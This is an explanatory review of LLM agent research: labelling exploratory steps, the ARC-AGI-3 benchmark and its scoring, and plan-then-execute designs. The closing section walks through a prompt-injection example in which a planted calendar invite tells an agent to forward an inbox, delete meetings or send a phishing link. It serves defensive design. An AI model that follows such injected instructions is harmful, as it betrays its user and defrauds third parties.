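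The thinker's success doesn't contradict the claim that thinking can't supply missing facts, because the thinker reads about failures that have already happened. Once the agent has failed to take the apple while holding a cup, the history contains the evidence for the rule, and only more thought can extract it.

### Labelling an agent's steps

Identifying the exploratory steps in a long run makes exploration easier to train or supervise. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort steps into three classes. A critical step belongs to a compact path to the solution, because it makes a required change or obtains evidence the agent needs. An exploratory step is off that path but usefully reduces uncertainty or tests a plausible option. A noisy step adds little, for instance by repeating a check or pursuing an option the agent has already ruled out.

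The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled each step of successful runs after reading the whole run. Sun and colleagues then trained another model to predict the label before the action runs, using only the history and the proposed step. If this model predicts "noisy", it writes a new thought and action, which the agent uses instead.

In this scheme, a step can be labeled critical even if its only purpose was to find something out. For example, opening a settings file is critical if the contents determine how the agent fixes a bug. Counting only the steps labeled exploratory would therefore understate how much an agent acts in order to learn.

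Under the scheme's rules, a command that fails because a tool is missing or a path is wrong can be exploratory if the error leads the agent to adapt. Repeating the command without changing anything counts as noisy, and so does a successful command that only confirms what the agent knew. In the apple example, the first failed attempt to take the apple would probably count as exploratory, although the agent wasn't exploring when it made it. The label depends on what the step contributed, whereas Kirsh and Maglio's definition depends on the actor's purpose.

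Even that attempt is debatable. Sun and colleagues specify that an uninformative response doesn't by itself rule anything out, and "Nothing happened" gives the agent almost no information. The response becomes useful only when the agent connects it with the cup, which another agent might not do.

Repetition can also be informative. Rerunning a test gives new evidence when the code has changed or the fault is intermittent. A program that flagged every repeated command would get both cases wrong.

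Hindsight labels can also undervalue a sensible action. The value of information is an average over everything an action might reveal, but the label reflects only what it did reveal. A check that had a good chance of finding the fault may return nothing usable and be labeled as noise. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a label describes one continuation, not the action's value across all possible futures.

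On 3,000 decisions kept out of training, their model predicted the hindsight label 72.5% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the best general-purpose model they tested. It was least reliable when it labelled a step exploratory. The hindsight label matched in only 57.5% of those cases, compared with 80.3% for noisy steps, so the exploratory label is a weak basis for giving steps special permissions.

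The labels were still good enough to improve agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work at a computer's command line, replacing the steps predicted to be noisy raised one agent's score from 37.1% to 48.3%. Replacing random steps at the same rate raised it to 40.8%, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on choosing the right steps. When the agent's own model judged and rewrote the steps, the score fell to 30.7%.

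### Activity without learning

Some agents keep acting without learning from the results. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, an agent started a server but kept concluding that it wasn't running. The agent was checking a list of IPv4 connections, while the server used IPv6, the other version of internet addresses. It kept launching the server and proposing more diagnostics. The run looked careful but relied on an untested assumption. Even in successful runs on web-search tasks, 60% of steps were labeled as noise.

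In the failed runs of an agent trained only on tasks, Ye and colleagues measured a repeated-action rate of 63.4% and an error-recovery rate of zero. With exploration training, the repeated-action rate was 24.9% and the error-recovery rate was 20.1%.

Other agents find new information but ignore it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions inside the environments of three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. The difference was largest on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, where gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of runs but used the command in only 0.5%.

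An agent might also leave such a file alone because using it looks like cheating, and low rates of use alone can't rule that out. But the prompt that made agents use the solutions most often also gave the best results on the original Terminal-Bench, which contained no solutions. This suggests that inattention is at least part of the problem.

Among Terminal-Bench runs in which gpt-oss-120b found the solution, it used that solution in 18% at the lowest reasoning setting and 46% at the highest. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every setting. On a set of software-repair tasks, agents with only a command line used the solutions about twice as often as agents that also had a file editor, though the editor helped agents complete more tasks. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start using it right away in familiar ways, without looking around first.

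A position paper, *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), goes further and argues that current language-model agents only vary how they sample actions from a fixed distribution, which it doesn't count as curiosity. On this view, a curious agent keeps a predictive model of its surroundings, improves it through interaction and uses it to choose what to do. The criticism seems right for an agent that merely tries things at random. It is less clearly right for the thinker's guesses about hidden rules or the notes in *Look Before You Leap*, which are written predictions that change with experience and guide later actions, even though the network's weights stay the same.

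An agent can make many attempts without trying different kinds of solutions. In *Beyond One Path*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2026) built ten text-based escape-room scenarios in which each stage has four solutions that work in different ways. In one, the player can deal with a beehive by putting on protective clothing, calming the bees with smoke, calling an expert or luring the swarm to a tree. Each agent got four attempts per scenario, and solutions it had used were blocked in later attempts. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 30 of 56 solutions, or 54%, while people averaged 80%.

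When one approach failed, the models tended to try it again with a different tool. EscapeAgent, an existing method for making agents search more widely, found more solutions, but it took many more steps and the individual attempts became less original. Park and colleagues attribute the extra solutions to more attempts at ideas the agents already had.

Their own method, ReDNA, groups failures by object, so the agent can see that everything it has tried on the beehive has failed. After enough failures, the model proposes new actions without seeing the goal or the earlier failures, because seeing them might make it discard unusual ideas too soon. It then gets the goal and the failures back and chooses among the proposals. With all four models they tested, the agent found more solutions with ReDNA than with plain ReAct.

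## A benchmark that charges for actions but not for thoughts

Each of these studies sets its own limits on steps and tokens, which makes it hard to compare how well their agents balance thinking and acting. In ARC-AGI-3, every agent can think for any length of time before a move, but its score depends on how many moves it makes.

ARC Prize released the full version in March 2026. Its games come without instructions, like the preview games that the graph-based explorer played. There are 25 public games and two private sets of 55, one of which is used for the official scores. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practising on the public games shouldn't help much.

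### What counts as an action

*ARC-AGI-3* defines an action as a turn in which the agent submits a move or other input that affects the game. Reasoning and tool calls don't count. An agent that can run code could write its own copy of a game and try 10,000 moves there without adding to its action count, while every key press in the real game counts, whether the agent is trying to win or just to see what happens. The paper distinguishes exploration, in which the player learns the rules and the goal, from execution, in which the player carries out a strategy. But the score combines the actions from both, so scoring doesn't require sorting moves into one or the other.

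Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, click on a square, or undo the last move. An undo counts as an action, so trying a move and taking it back uses two actions. In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, students in the exploration mode could take moves back without penalty. The game does not change while the agent thinks, so the agent never has to act to gain time.

### How the score works

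The score for a level is:

S = min( 1.15, h / a )²

Here *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the human baseline. To find *h*, ARC Prize had ten members of the public play each game for the first time and took the median number of actions among those who completed the level. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero.

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and the agent needs 40. Then h / a is 0.5, and the agent scores 0.5² = 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous. An agent that needs 100 actions gets 4%. That is the lowest score above zero on the official leaderboard, because ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline.

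Later levels count for more. The score for a game with *n* levels, of which the agent completes the first *k*, is:

E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) )

In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. If the agent takes 40 actions instead of 20 on the third level and matches the baseline on the others, it scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 4 + 5) / 15 = 85%. If it does this on the last level instead, it scores 75%. The first term limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that fails the last level gets at most 10/15, however efficient it was on the first four. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

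The paper is inconsistent about the bonus for beating the baseline. Its text caps the score for a level at 115%, but its formula squares 1.15, which allows 132%. If the agent that was slow on the third level did far better than the baseline on the last two, it would score 94% under the text's cap and 100% under the formula.

The models are told only that they are playing a game and should win, not how ARC Prize scores them. A low number of actions is therefore a sign that a model understood the game quickly, not that it was trying to save moves.

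### From below 1% to 100%

The best verified score rose from almost nothing to the maximum in eight months.

| When (2026) | Model | ARC Prize's own harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
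| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The early models failed in ways that more moves wouldn't have fixed. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* presents ARC Prize's review of 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that this review found some agents noticed what a single action did but didn't turn that into a correct rule for the whole game. Others mistook the game for one they knew, or got through an early level without learning anything they could use later.

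*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) gives 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8, as the best verified score at the end of June. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that less than four weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had beaten. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated the games into algebraic notation.

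ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-6 Astra doing something similar. One of its notes reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is a plan for three changes to two coloured mechanisms. In its most efficient runs, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

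Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the features the model's developer built for long tasks. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. That reasoning is kept in a form ARC Prize can't read, which is a problem for anyone who has to monitor such an agent.

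Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points this out, but its title overstates the harness's role. In the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times Sol's score, so the better model and the better harness each made a large difference.

On ARC Prize's *Results* page, which covers results up to November 20, GPT-6.2 has 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The page doesn't name the harness, but these are evidently Provider Adapter scores. In the Standard harness results that ARC Prize released on December 4, the order of Claude and GPT is reversed, with Fable 5.2 at 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5% to 49.8%. Many smaller models still can't play the games in any setting ARC Prize has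 reported. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, scored 2.82%.

### Working the game out again before every move

The idea of testing models with their own memory features came out of a dispute in July. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an open problem in mathematics, did so badly at simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes with them, but it had to work out the game again before each move.

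This left the agent in much the same position as someone watching a Tetris player's keystrokes. If it pressed a key to find out whether a red square was a wall, it could see the key press and the new screen on the next turn, but it had to guess why it had pressed the key unless it had written down the question.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen of 64 × 64 squares takes 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most 42 screens. On a long level, the agent would lose the results of its first experiments while it still needed them.

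OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning lets the model keep its earlier private reasoning. When a conversation grows too long, compaction replaces it with a summary instead of dropping the early part. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch each time. OpenAI reported the two changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

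ARC Prize used a bare harness partly because it wanted to compare models on equal terms. The instructions told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so the model could have written down whatever it needed. ARC Prize had also seen how much a specially built harness can distort a score. On one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the score was 0% with or without it.

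Neither setting is that kind of aid, however. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every user of a model. That distinction seems right. The people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a model that keeps its reasoning plays under conditions closer to theirs.

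OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's finding. They also suggest that keeping private reasoning explains only part of the improvement. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness and 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. At that setting there should be little or no private reasoning to keep, so most of the improvement probably came from how the adapter handled the rest of the conversation.

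### Why longer thoughts made the runs cheaper

Russell and Wefald's formula for the value of a thought subtracts a penalty, *c*, for the thinking itself. In the ARC-AGI-3 score, *c* is zero, so an agent can think until no further thought could change its move without lowering its score. Astra's computing bill mostly went down, although one would expect unpenalized thinking to raise it.

| Reasoning effort | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter |
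|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $49,800 | $23,500 | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | $38,200 | $21,300 | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | $48,100 | $19,300 | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | $40,700 | $18,800 | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | $37,300 | $18,100 | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | $26,100 | $17,300 | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize doesn't give a reason, but the likely one is that an agent that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves. Each move is a separate request, and for each request the model has to read the conversation so far. The bill is therefore roughly:

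total cost = N · (r + t)

The total cost of a run is *N*(*r* + *t*), where *N* is the number of actions, *r* is the cost of reading the conversation before each action, and *t* is the cost of thinking before each action. Suppose reading costs 10 cents per action. An agent that spends 2 cents per action on thinking and needs 300 actions costs $36. If it spends 8 cents per action and needs only 150, it costs $27, even though its total spending on thinking doubles. When *r* is large, as it is when each screen contains thousands of characters, even a modest reduction in actions can cover the cost of much more thinking.

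The Provider Adapter gives the cleaner comparison because Astra completed nearly everything at every effort setting. With it, the cost fell with each increase in effort, and maximum effort cost 26% less than no reasoning. In the Standard harness, the runs didn't all cover the same levels, because an agent that gets stuck early reaches its action limit and never plays the later ones. That may be why low effort cost less than medium, but it doesn't explain why low effort scored worse than no reasoning.

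Shen and colleagues found that longer thoughts soon stopped helping an agent on websites, where the fact it needed was often on a page it hadn't opened. In these games, a few screens can contain evidence for a rule that applies to the whole game, so the agent has more to reason about.

The thinking is still expensive. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra cost about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

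### Writing the rules down as a program

An agent that can run code has another way to save moves. It can write a program that imitates the game and try things out there. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness around this idea, and it works in four steps:

1. The agent writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current screen, the action and anything the program has stored from earlier turns.
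2. The harness replays every recorded action in the program and lists the predictions that turned out wrong. The agent revises the program and runs the check again.
3. The harness searches inside the program for a series of actions that reaches a target. The agent sets the target, which can be the end of the level or a situation where it could test a rule it is unsure of.
4. The harness carries out the plan in the real game one action at a time. At the first screen that differs from the prediction, it discards the rest of the plan and returns control to the agent.

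On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming harness. With Schema, it completed all 25 games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

Zeng and colleagues tested the parts of the harness by removing them one at a time and having a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, play the ten longest games. The full harness scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without the replay check, to 59.2% without the search, and to 58.8% when the agent described the rules in prose instead of a program. Removing the check on each action as it happened lowered the score most, to 52.4%. In one game, the player has to refuel at stations that each work only once, but the agent's program treated them as reusable. Without the check, the agent carried on for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran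 out of energy. Roboticists in the 1980s had to chase after their machines because of the same problem.

Rodionov ran a more controlled comparison of four versions of one Codex-based agent, all able to write and run code. The first had to maintain only a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program that imitated the game. The third got regular prompts to simplify the program by replacing special cases with general rules. The fourth also had to make its program reproduce every recorded screen exactly, and it was given a fixed format and checking tools. Each version played the 25 public games once with GPT-5.4 and once with GPT-5.5 at each of two levels of reasoning effort.

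The version with replay checks came first in all four settings, sometimes narrowly, but it used far more resources. Maintaining a program did not clearly help by itself, and with GPT-5.5, the agent that kept only a written description did better than the one that also maintained a program. Prompts to simplify helped in three of the four settings. A better model or more reasoning effort often made a larger difference than any of these requirements.

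This is compatible with the results of Zeng and colleagues, whose agent did worse with prose than with a program checked at each action, but better with prose than with an unchecked program. In both studies, a program was worth writing mainly when something compared its predictions with the real game. An unchecked program can mislead an agent as easily as a wrong sentence can, and it takes longer to write.

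Rodionov then tried a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With replay checks, it completed every public level at the two highest effort settings, scoring about 99% and using less than half the actions of the human baseline. At maximum effort, though, the model no longer needed the checks to play efficiently. With only a written description, it also completed every level and used 41% fewer actions than the baseline. Replay checks still gave a somewhat higher score and worked at lower effort.

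These results cover only the public games, which came out before GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model may have seen them in training. The written description may also have been more useful than it sounds. Zeng and colleagues ran the same model at maximum effort in plain Codex, without instructions to keep a description of the game, and it scored 62.3% and completed 15 of the 25 games. The two studies differ in other ways too, but even a strong model seems to gain from having to keep an organised account of what it has learned.

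Strong models also build some of these tools themselves. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code. It wrote a route finder for a maze game, then added separate programs for combat and for the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined work of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code and did not even have a notepad.

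Written records help smaller models as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tests its guesses with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition. Frieder attributes the result to many small design and training choices rather than any single one.

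### What the average tester scored

ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Both figures can be right, because the first is the share of games that people can solve and the second is the average tester's score.

A game qualified for the benchmark if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. So 100% means that for every game there is someone who can solve it, not that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline is the median among only the people who completed the level, which makes it stricter than a median that counts everyone who tried.

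Suppose five people try a level with a baseline of 30 actions. Two give up, and the others finish in 20, 30 and 45 actions. With scores limited to 115%, the three who finished score 115%, 100% and 44%, and the average for all five is about 52%. The players did badly only by comparison with the median, and the level is clearly solvable. Squaring also lowers the average, because it reduces slow players' scores a lot while the limit lets fast players gain only a little.

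A score of 100% therefore means playing like a fairly successful tester on every level of every game, which few people would manage. Sol's July score of 38.3% looks poor next to 100%, but it is less than 10 points below 48%. The conclusion about Astra doesn't change, because Astra beat the stricter standard.

### Where a wrong move costs as much as a right one

ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence, and it acknowledges that the games are narrow. Each game has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. That makes experiments unusually informative. An agent that has seen a key open a door once can rely on it, and a single wrong prediction proves that its program is wrong. Outside such games, a software test may fail intermittently, so a wrong prediction may be due to chance. A website may also change overnight, so a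 program that reproduces every past observation may still make wrong predictions the next day.

Thinking is also safer in these games than in many real settings, because the game pauses until the agent acts. A customer or an aircraft that needs a landing slot won't wait while the agent thinks.

Mistakes in the games can waste moves, lose a life or force the player to restart a level, but they harm nobody. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that counting actions also accounts for risk, since an agent that acts less faces fewer hazards. This is reasonable when all actions are about equally dangerous, but outside games they rarely are. An agent checking whether anything still uses the old date module could switch it off for one customer at a time and switch it back on if something broke, which might take dozens of actions. Deleting the module from the live server would take only one action, but it could break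 the software for every customer at once.

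## Planning first and acting afterwards

An interleaved agent decides on each action immediately before taking it, which leaves little time to stop a harmful one, such as deleting the date module from the live server. A plan-then-execute agent writes out its whole course of action first, so a person or a program can check the plan before the agent changes anything. On some tasks, planning first also takes less computation than reasoning afresh at every step, and it makes the agent harder to hijack through the text it reads. But the agent has to decide what to do before it has seen what it will find.

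### The planner, the plan and the executor

The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives two early examples of the design. ReWOO separated planning from execution to reduce exchanges between the model and its tools, and HuggingGPT used one language model to assign work to many specialised models. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the usual parts. The planner is a strong language model that turns the user's request into a plan, which may be a numbered list, a structured file that names a tool for each step, or a graph of the dependencies between steps. The executor carries out the steps. It can be a smaller model, ordinary code, or an interleaved agent that works on one step at a time. Some systems add a verifier, a person or program that inspects the plan before anything runs.

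Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, use the question of whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. A plan for it could have four steps:

1. Look up how many people Google employs.
2. Find the parent company of Instagram.
3. Look up how many people the company from step 2 employs.
4. Compare the numbers from steps 1 and 3.

The planner can write the plan without the parent company's name, Meta. It writes a reference to the result of step 2, and the executor fills in the name later. A plan can therefore leave a value unspecified, as long as the planner can specify how later steps will use it.

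The agent also needs a rule for when to plan again. Without one it would carry on regardless after a surprise, as the robots of the 1980s did. Otani and colleagues use a simple rule, which is to replan when a tool call fails. If *q* is the question, *a* an action, *o* its result and π the language model, the two designs differ as follows:

Interleaved: aₜ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Full plan: (a₁, …, a_T) ~ π(q), and after a failure at step *k*, the rest of the plan ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

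The interleaved agent calls the model before every action, while the planning agent calls it once and then again only after a failure. After a failure, the model receives the same history that an interleaved agent would have seen.

### What fresh reasoning at every step buys

Otani and colleagues compared the designs on about 3,000 questions that an agent answers by calling tools. Some questions required querying a structured database of facts, and others required searching Wikipedia. The comparison used four language models and kept the prompts, tools and worked examples the same for both designs. Each agent could make up to 30 tool calls and retry up to eight times after failures.

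Neither design was consistently more accurate, but the interleaved agents read 1.3 to 4.7 times as many tokens. These are four of the twenty comparisons:

| Questions and model | Correct, full plan | Correct, step by step | Tokens read, full plan | Tokens read, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro (database), GPT-4.1-mini | 80.4% | 80.6% | 43,719 | 119,431 |
| KQA Pro (database), GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
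| GrailQA (database), Gemini-3-Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 14,493 | 51,923 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia), Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Planning first saves tokens because the agent reads less. An interleaved agent rereads the tool descriptions and the history before each action, so the difference was largest on KQA Pro, which has 27 tools. Three of the four models wrote more text with a full plan, while GPT-5-mini wrote less. Providers usually charge more for written tokens than for read ones, so the percentage saved in money can be smaller than the percentage saved in tokens.

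Gemini-3-Flash did badly step by step because it kept repeating calls. It made the same call with the same arguments at least twice on 29.3% of the GrailQA questions, compared with 1.9% when it planned ahead. On the Wikipedia questions, when the search tool could return only one document, the rates were 66.9% step by step and 13.9% with planning. In one case it looked up the film director John Schlesinger's occupations, got an error and sent the same query again. Otani and colleagues suspect that planning ahead helps here because a model that has to rewrite the rest of its plan is more likely to reconsider its approach than one that only has to produce the next call.

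Some results went against the average. On the Wikipedia questions, Qwen3-235B did almost ten percentage points better working step by step, and GPT-4.1-mini did three points better. Fresh reasoning might help more there because searching text is less predictable than querying a database, but the evidence for this is weak at most, since the other two models did slightly worse step by step on the same questions.

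There are better reasons not to extend the result to every kind of task. The steps needed to answer these questions can mostly be worked out from their wording, and the databases don't change while the agent works. Lookups don't change anything either, so a bad step only wastes tokens. The agent also replans only when a call fails. If step 2 returned the wrong company, the agent would look up that company's employees and confidently give a wrong answer, whereas an interleaved agent would at least have a chance to notice the mistake. Otani and colleagues themselves expect step-by-step reasoning to remain preferable for exploratory or highly uncertain tasks.

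*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, makes the general claim that planning first works when the environment is predictable enough for the plan to stay valid. It cites this study as a challenge to interleaving by default and adds that there is still no clean test of the general claim. Such a test would have to vary how predictable the environment is while keeping the task the same.

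### Whether agents follow their plans

In that experiment the harness ran the plan exactly as written. Many agents instead write a plan that the harness puts in the prompt, and an ordinary interleaved agent then does the task, using the plan as advice.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the household game ALFWorld, software repairs and two sets of web tasks, under three conditions. In the first, the agent reasoned step by step without declaring a plan. In the second, the model chose a type of plan and wrote one, and the same step-by-step agent received it as text. In the third, a program passed the task to an executor built to enforce the structure of the chosen type of plan.

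To score the second condition, a rule-based checker searched the record of each run for every checkable step of the plan. The steps had to appear in the declared order, but the agent could do other things in between. By this standard, agents kept to their plans in 21.5% to 27.4% of runs on ALFWorld, 28.2% to 44.6% on the web tasks of Mind2Web, 12.1% to 25.4% on software repairs, and 42.2% to 67.9% on WebArena, the other set of web tasks. The paper's summary gives the range for the first three as 22% to 45%, which leaves out the lowest result.

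Agents followed long plans least often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 36.5% to 49.6% of plans with four or five steps, 4.8% to 21.4% of plans with six or seven, and almost none that were longer. Part of this decline is expected because each extra step is another chance to deviate. If an agent carries out each step as planned 85% of the time, it follows a four-step plan to the end in 52% of runs and an eight-step plan in 27%. The observed decline is steeper than in this example.

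These percentages depend on a judgement that people find hard to make. Two people who checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed with each other only at a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The decline with length is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

Enforcing the plan changed the results a great deal, though not always for the better. These are the success rates for one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

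| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | Software repairs | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no declared plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Step by step, plan in the prompt | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Fixed plan, no replanning | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Subtasks handed to separate workers | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Several plans tried, best run chosen | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

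Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference. A fixed plan without replanning helped in the household game, where the tasks follow a few patterns, but hurt performance on web tasks. Trying several plans has the advantage of giving the agent several attempts. When Oota and colleagues also gave the step-by-step agent three attempts, with the same judge choosing among them, trying several plans was still better by 12 to 38 percentage points on ALFWorld. However, this method requires the agent to start again from the same state after a failed attempt, which is impossible in most live systems.

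### When leaving the plan is sensible

An agent that departs from its plan may be adapting to what it has found. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software. Its standard plan has four phases. The agent finds the relevant code, writes a test that reproduces the bug, changes the code, and tests the change. They scored how well each run followed the plan with:

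PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of the planned phases that occurred, POC is the share that occurred in the right order, and PPF falls when the agent does things outside the plan. Suppose an agent goes through all four phases and does nothing else, but writes its test before looking at the code. Three of the four phases are still in order, so POC is 0.75 and the score is about 0.91.

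Three of the four models often skipped the reproduction test. GPT-5 mini skipped it mainly on easier problems, where the bug report already made the bug's location clear, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. If anything, it followed the plan slightly more closely in failed runs than in successful ones. Two other models clearly followed the plan more closely in successful runs.

All four models repaired fewer bugs without the standard plan, including the DeepSeek models, which had followed it least. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four. An incomplete plan, such as one that left out the reproduction test, could be worse than no plan, although one model's results partly reflect many badly formatted tool calls. Yet each model also repaired a few bugs only when it had no plan. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan had required a reproduction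 test, the test was wrong, and the agent spent the run trying to satisfy it because the plan included no instruction to question the test.

### Asking a person to approve the plan

Some coding agents, including Claude Code, have a plan mode in which the agent can read files and search the project but can't change anything. It then presents a plan, and the user accepts it, asks for changes or rejects it.

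Restricting the agent to reading while it plans limits the evidence it can use. An agent tidying up the date module could search for every file that mentions it, but couldn't delete the module to see which tests fail. A sensible plan would therefore include that experiment and what to do with the result, such as deleting the module in a copy, running the tests and stopping if any fail. The user then approves a conditional plan before anyone knows which branch the agent will take.

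There is little direct evidence on how well people judge such plans. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

In the nearest measurement, Oota and colleagues had a language model rate ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 for how well they suited the task. The ratings hardly predicted success, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.18. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans for step-by-step execution averaged 2.84 and led to success 48% of the time, while its plans for the method that tries several plans averaged 2.53 and led to success 91% of the time. Most plans scored near the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate with success, and a person who knows the project might judge plans better than the model did. A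 reviewer concerned with safety also has a different task, which is to find steps that shouldn't happen. A step like "delete the module on the live server" is easy to spot in a list, but it is harder to tell from a plan whether its assumptions about the project are true.

Approval is also less useful if the agent can depart from the plan. A user who approves eight steps knows what the agent currently intends to do, but in most of Oota and colleagues' runs, an agent with the plan in its prompt did something else. The harness can prevent this by refusing any call that isn't in the plan. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tool it needs for the current step, so that an agent adding up costs can't send an email. They also recommend that it stop for a second approval before anything irreversible, such as a payment or a change to a live database.

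### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

A harness that enforces the plan also helps protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page or an email as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions in the page or email. An interleaved agent is especially exposed because it chooses its next action just after reading. If the plan is complete before the agent reads any untrusted text, that text can't add a step.

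Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that can read a calendar and send email. The user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant plans to read today's calendar and then email the result to John's address, which the user's request supplies. Suppose an attacker has sent the user a meeting invitation whose description is now in the calendar.

| What the attacker's text asks for | Effect with the fixed plan |
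|---|---|
| Forward the user's inbox to the attacker | Blocked, because the plan has no such step |
| Send the schedule to the attacker instead of John | Blocked, because the plan already contains John's address |
| Delete tomorrow's meetings | Blocked, because the plan has no such step |
| Tell John that the 3 p.m. meeting has moved, and add a link to a false login page | Still possible, because the body of the email comes from the calendar |

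In the last case, the agent does exactly what the user approved, but John receives a fraudulent message from someone he trusts. The plan fixes which tools the agent calls and in what order, which security engineers call control-flow integrity, but it doesn't protect the data passed between steps.

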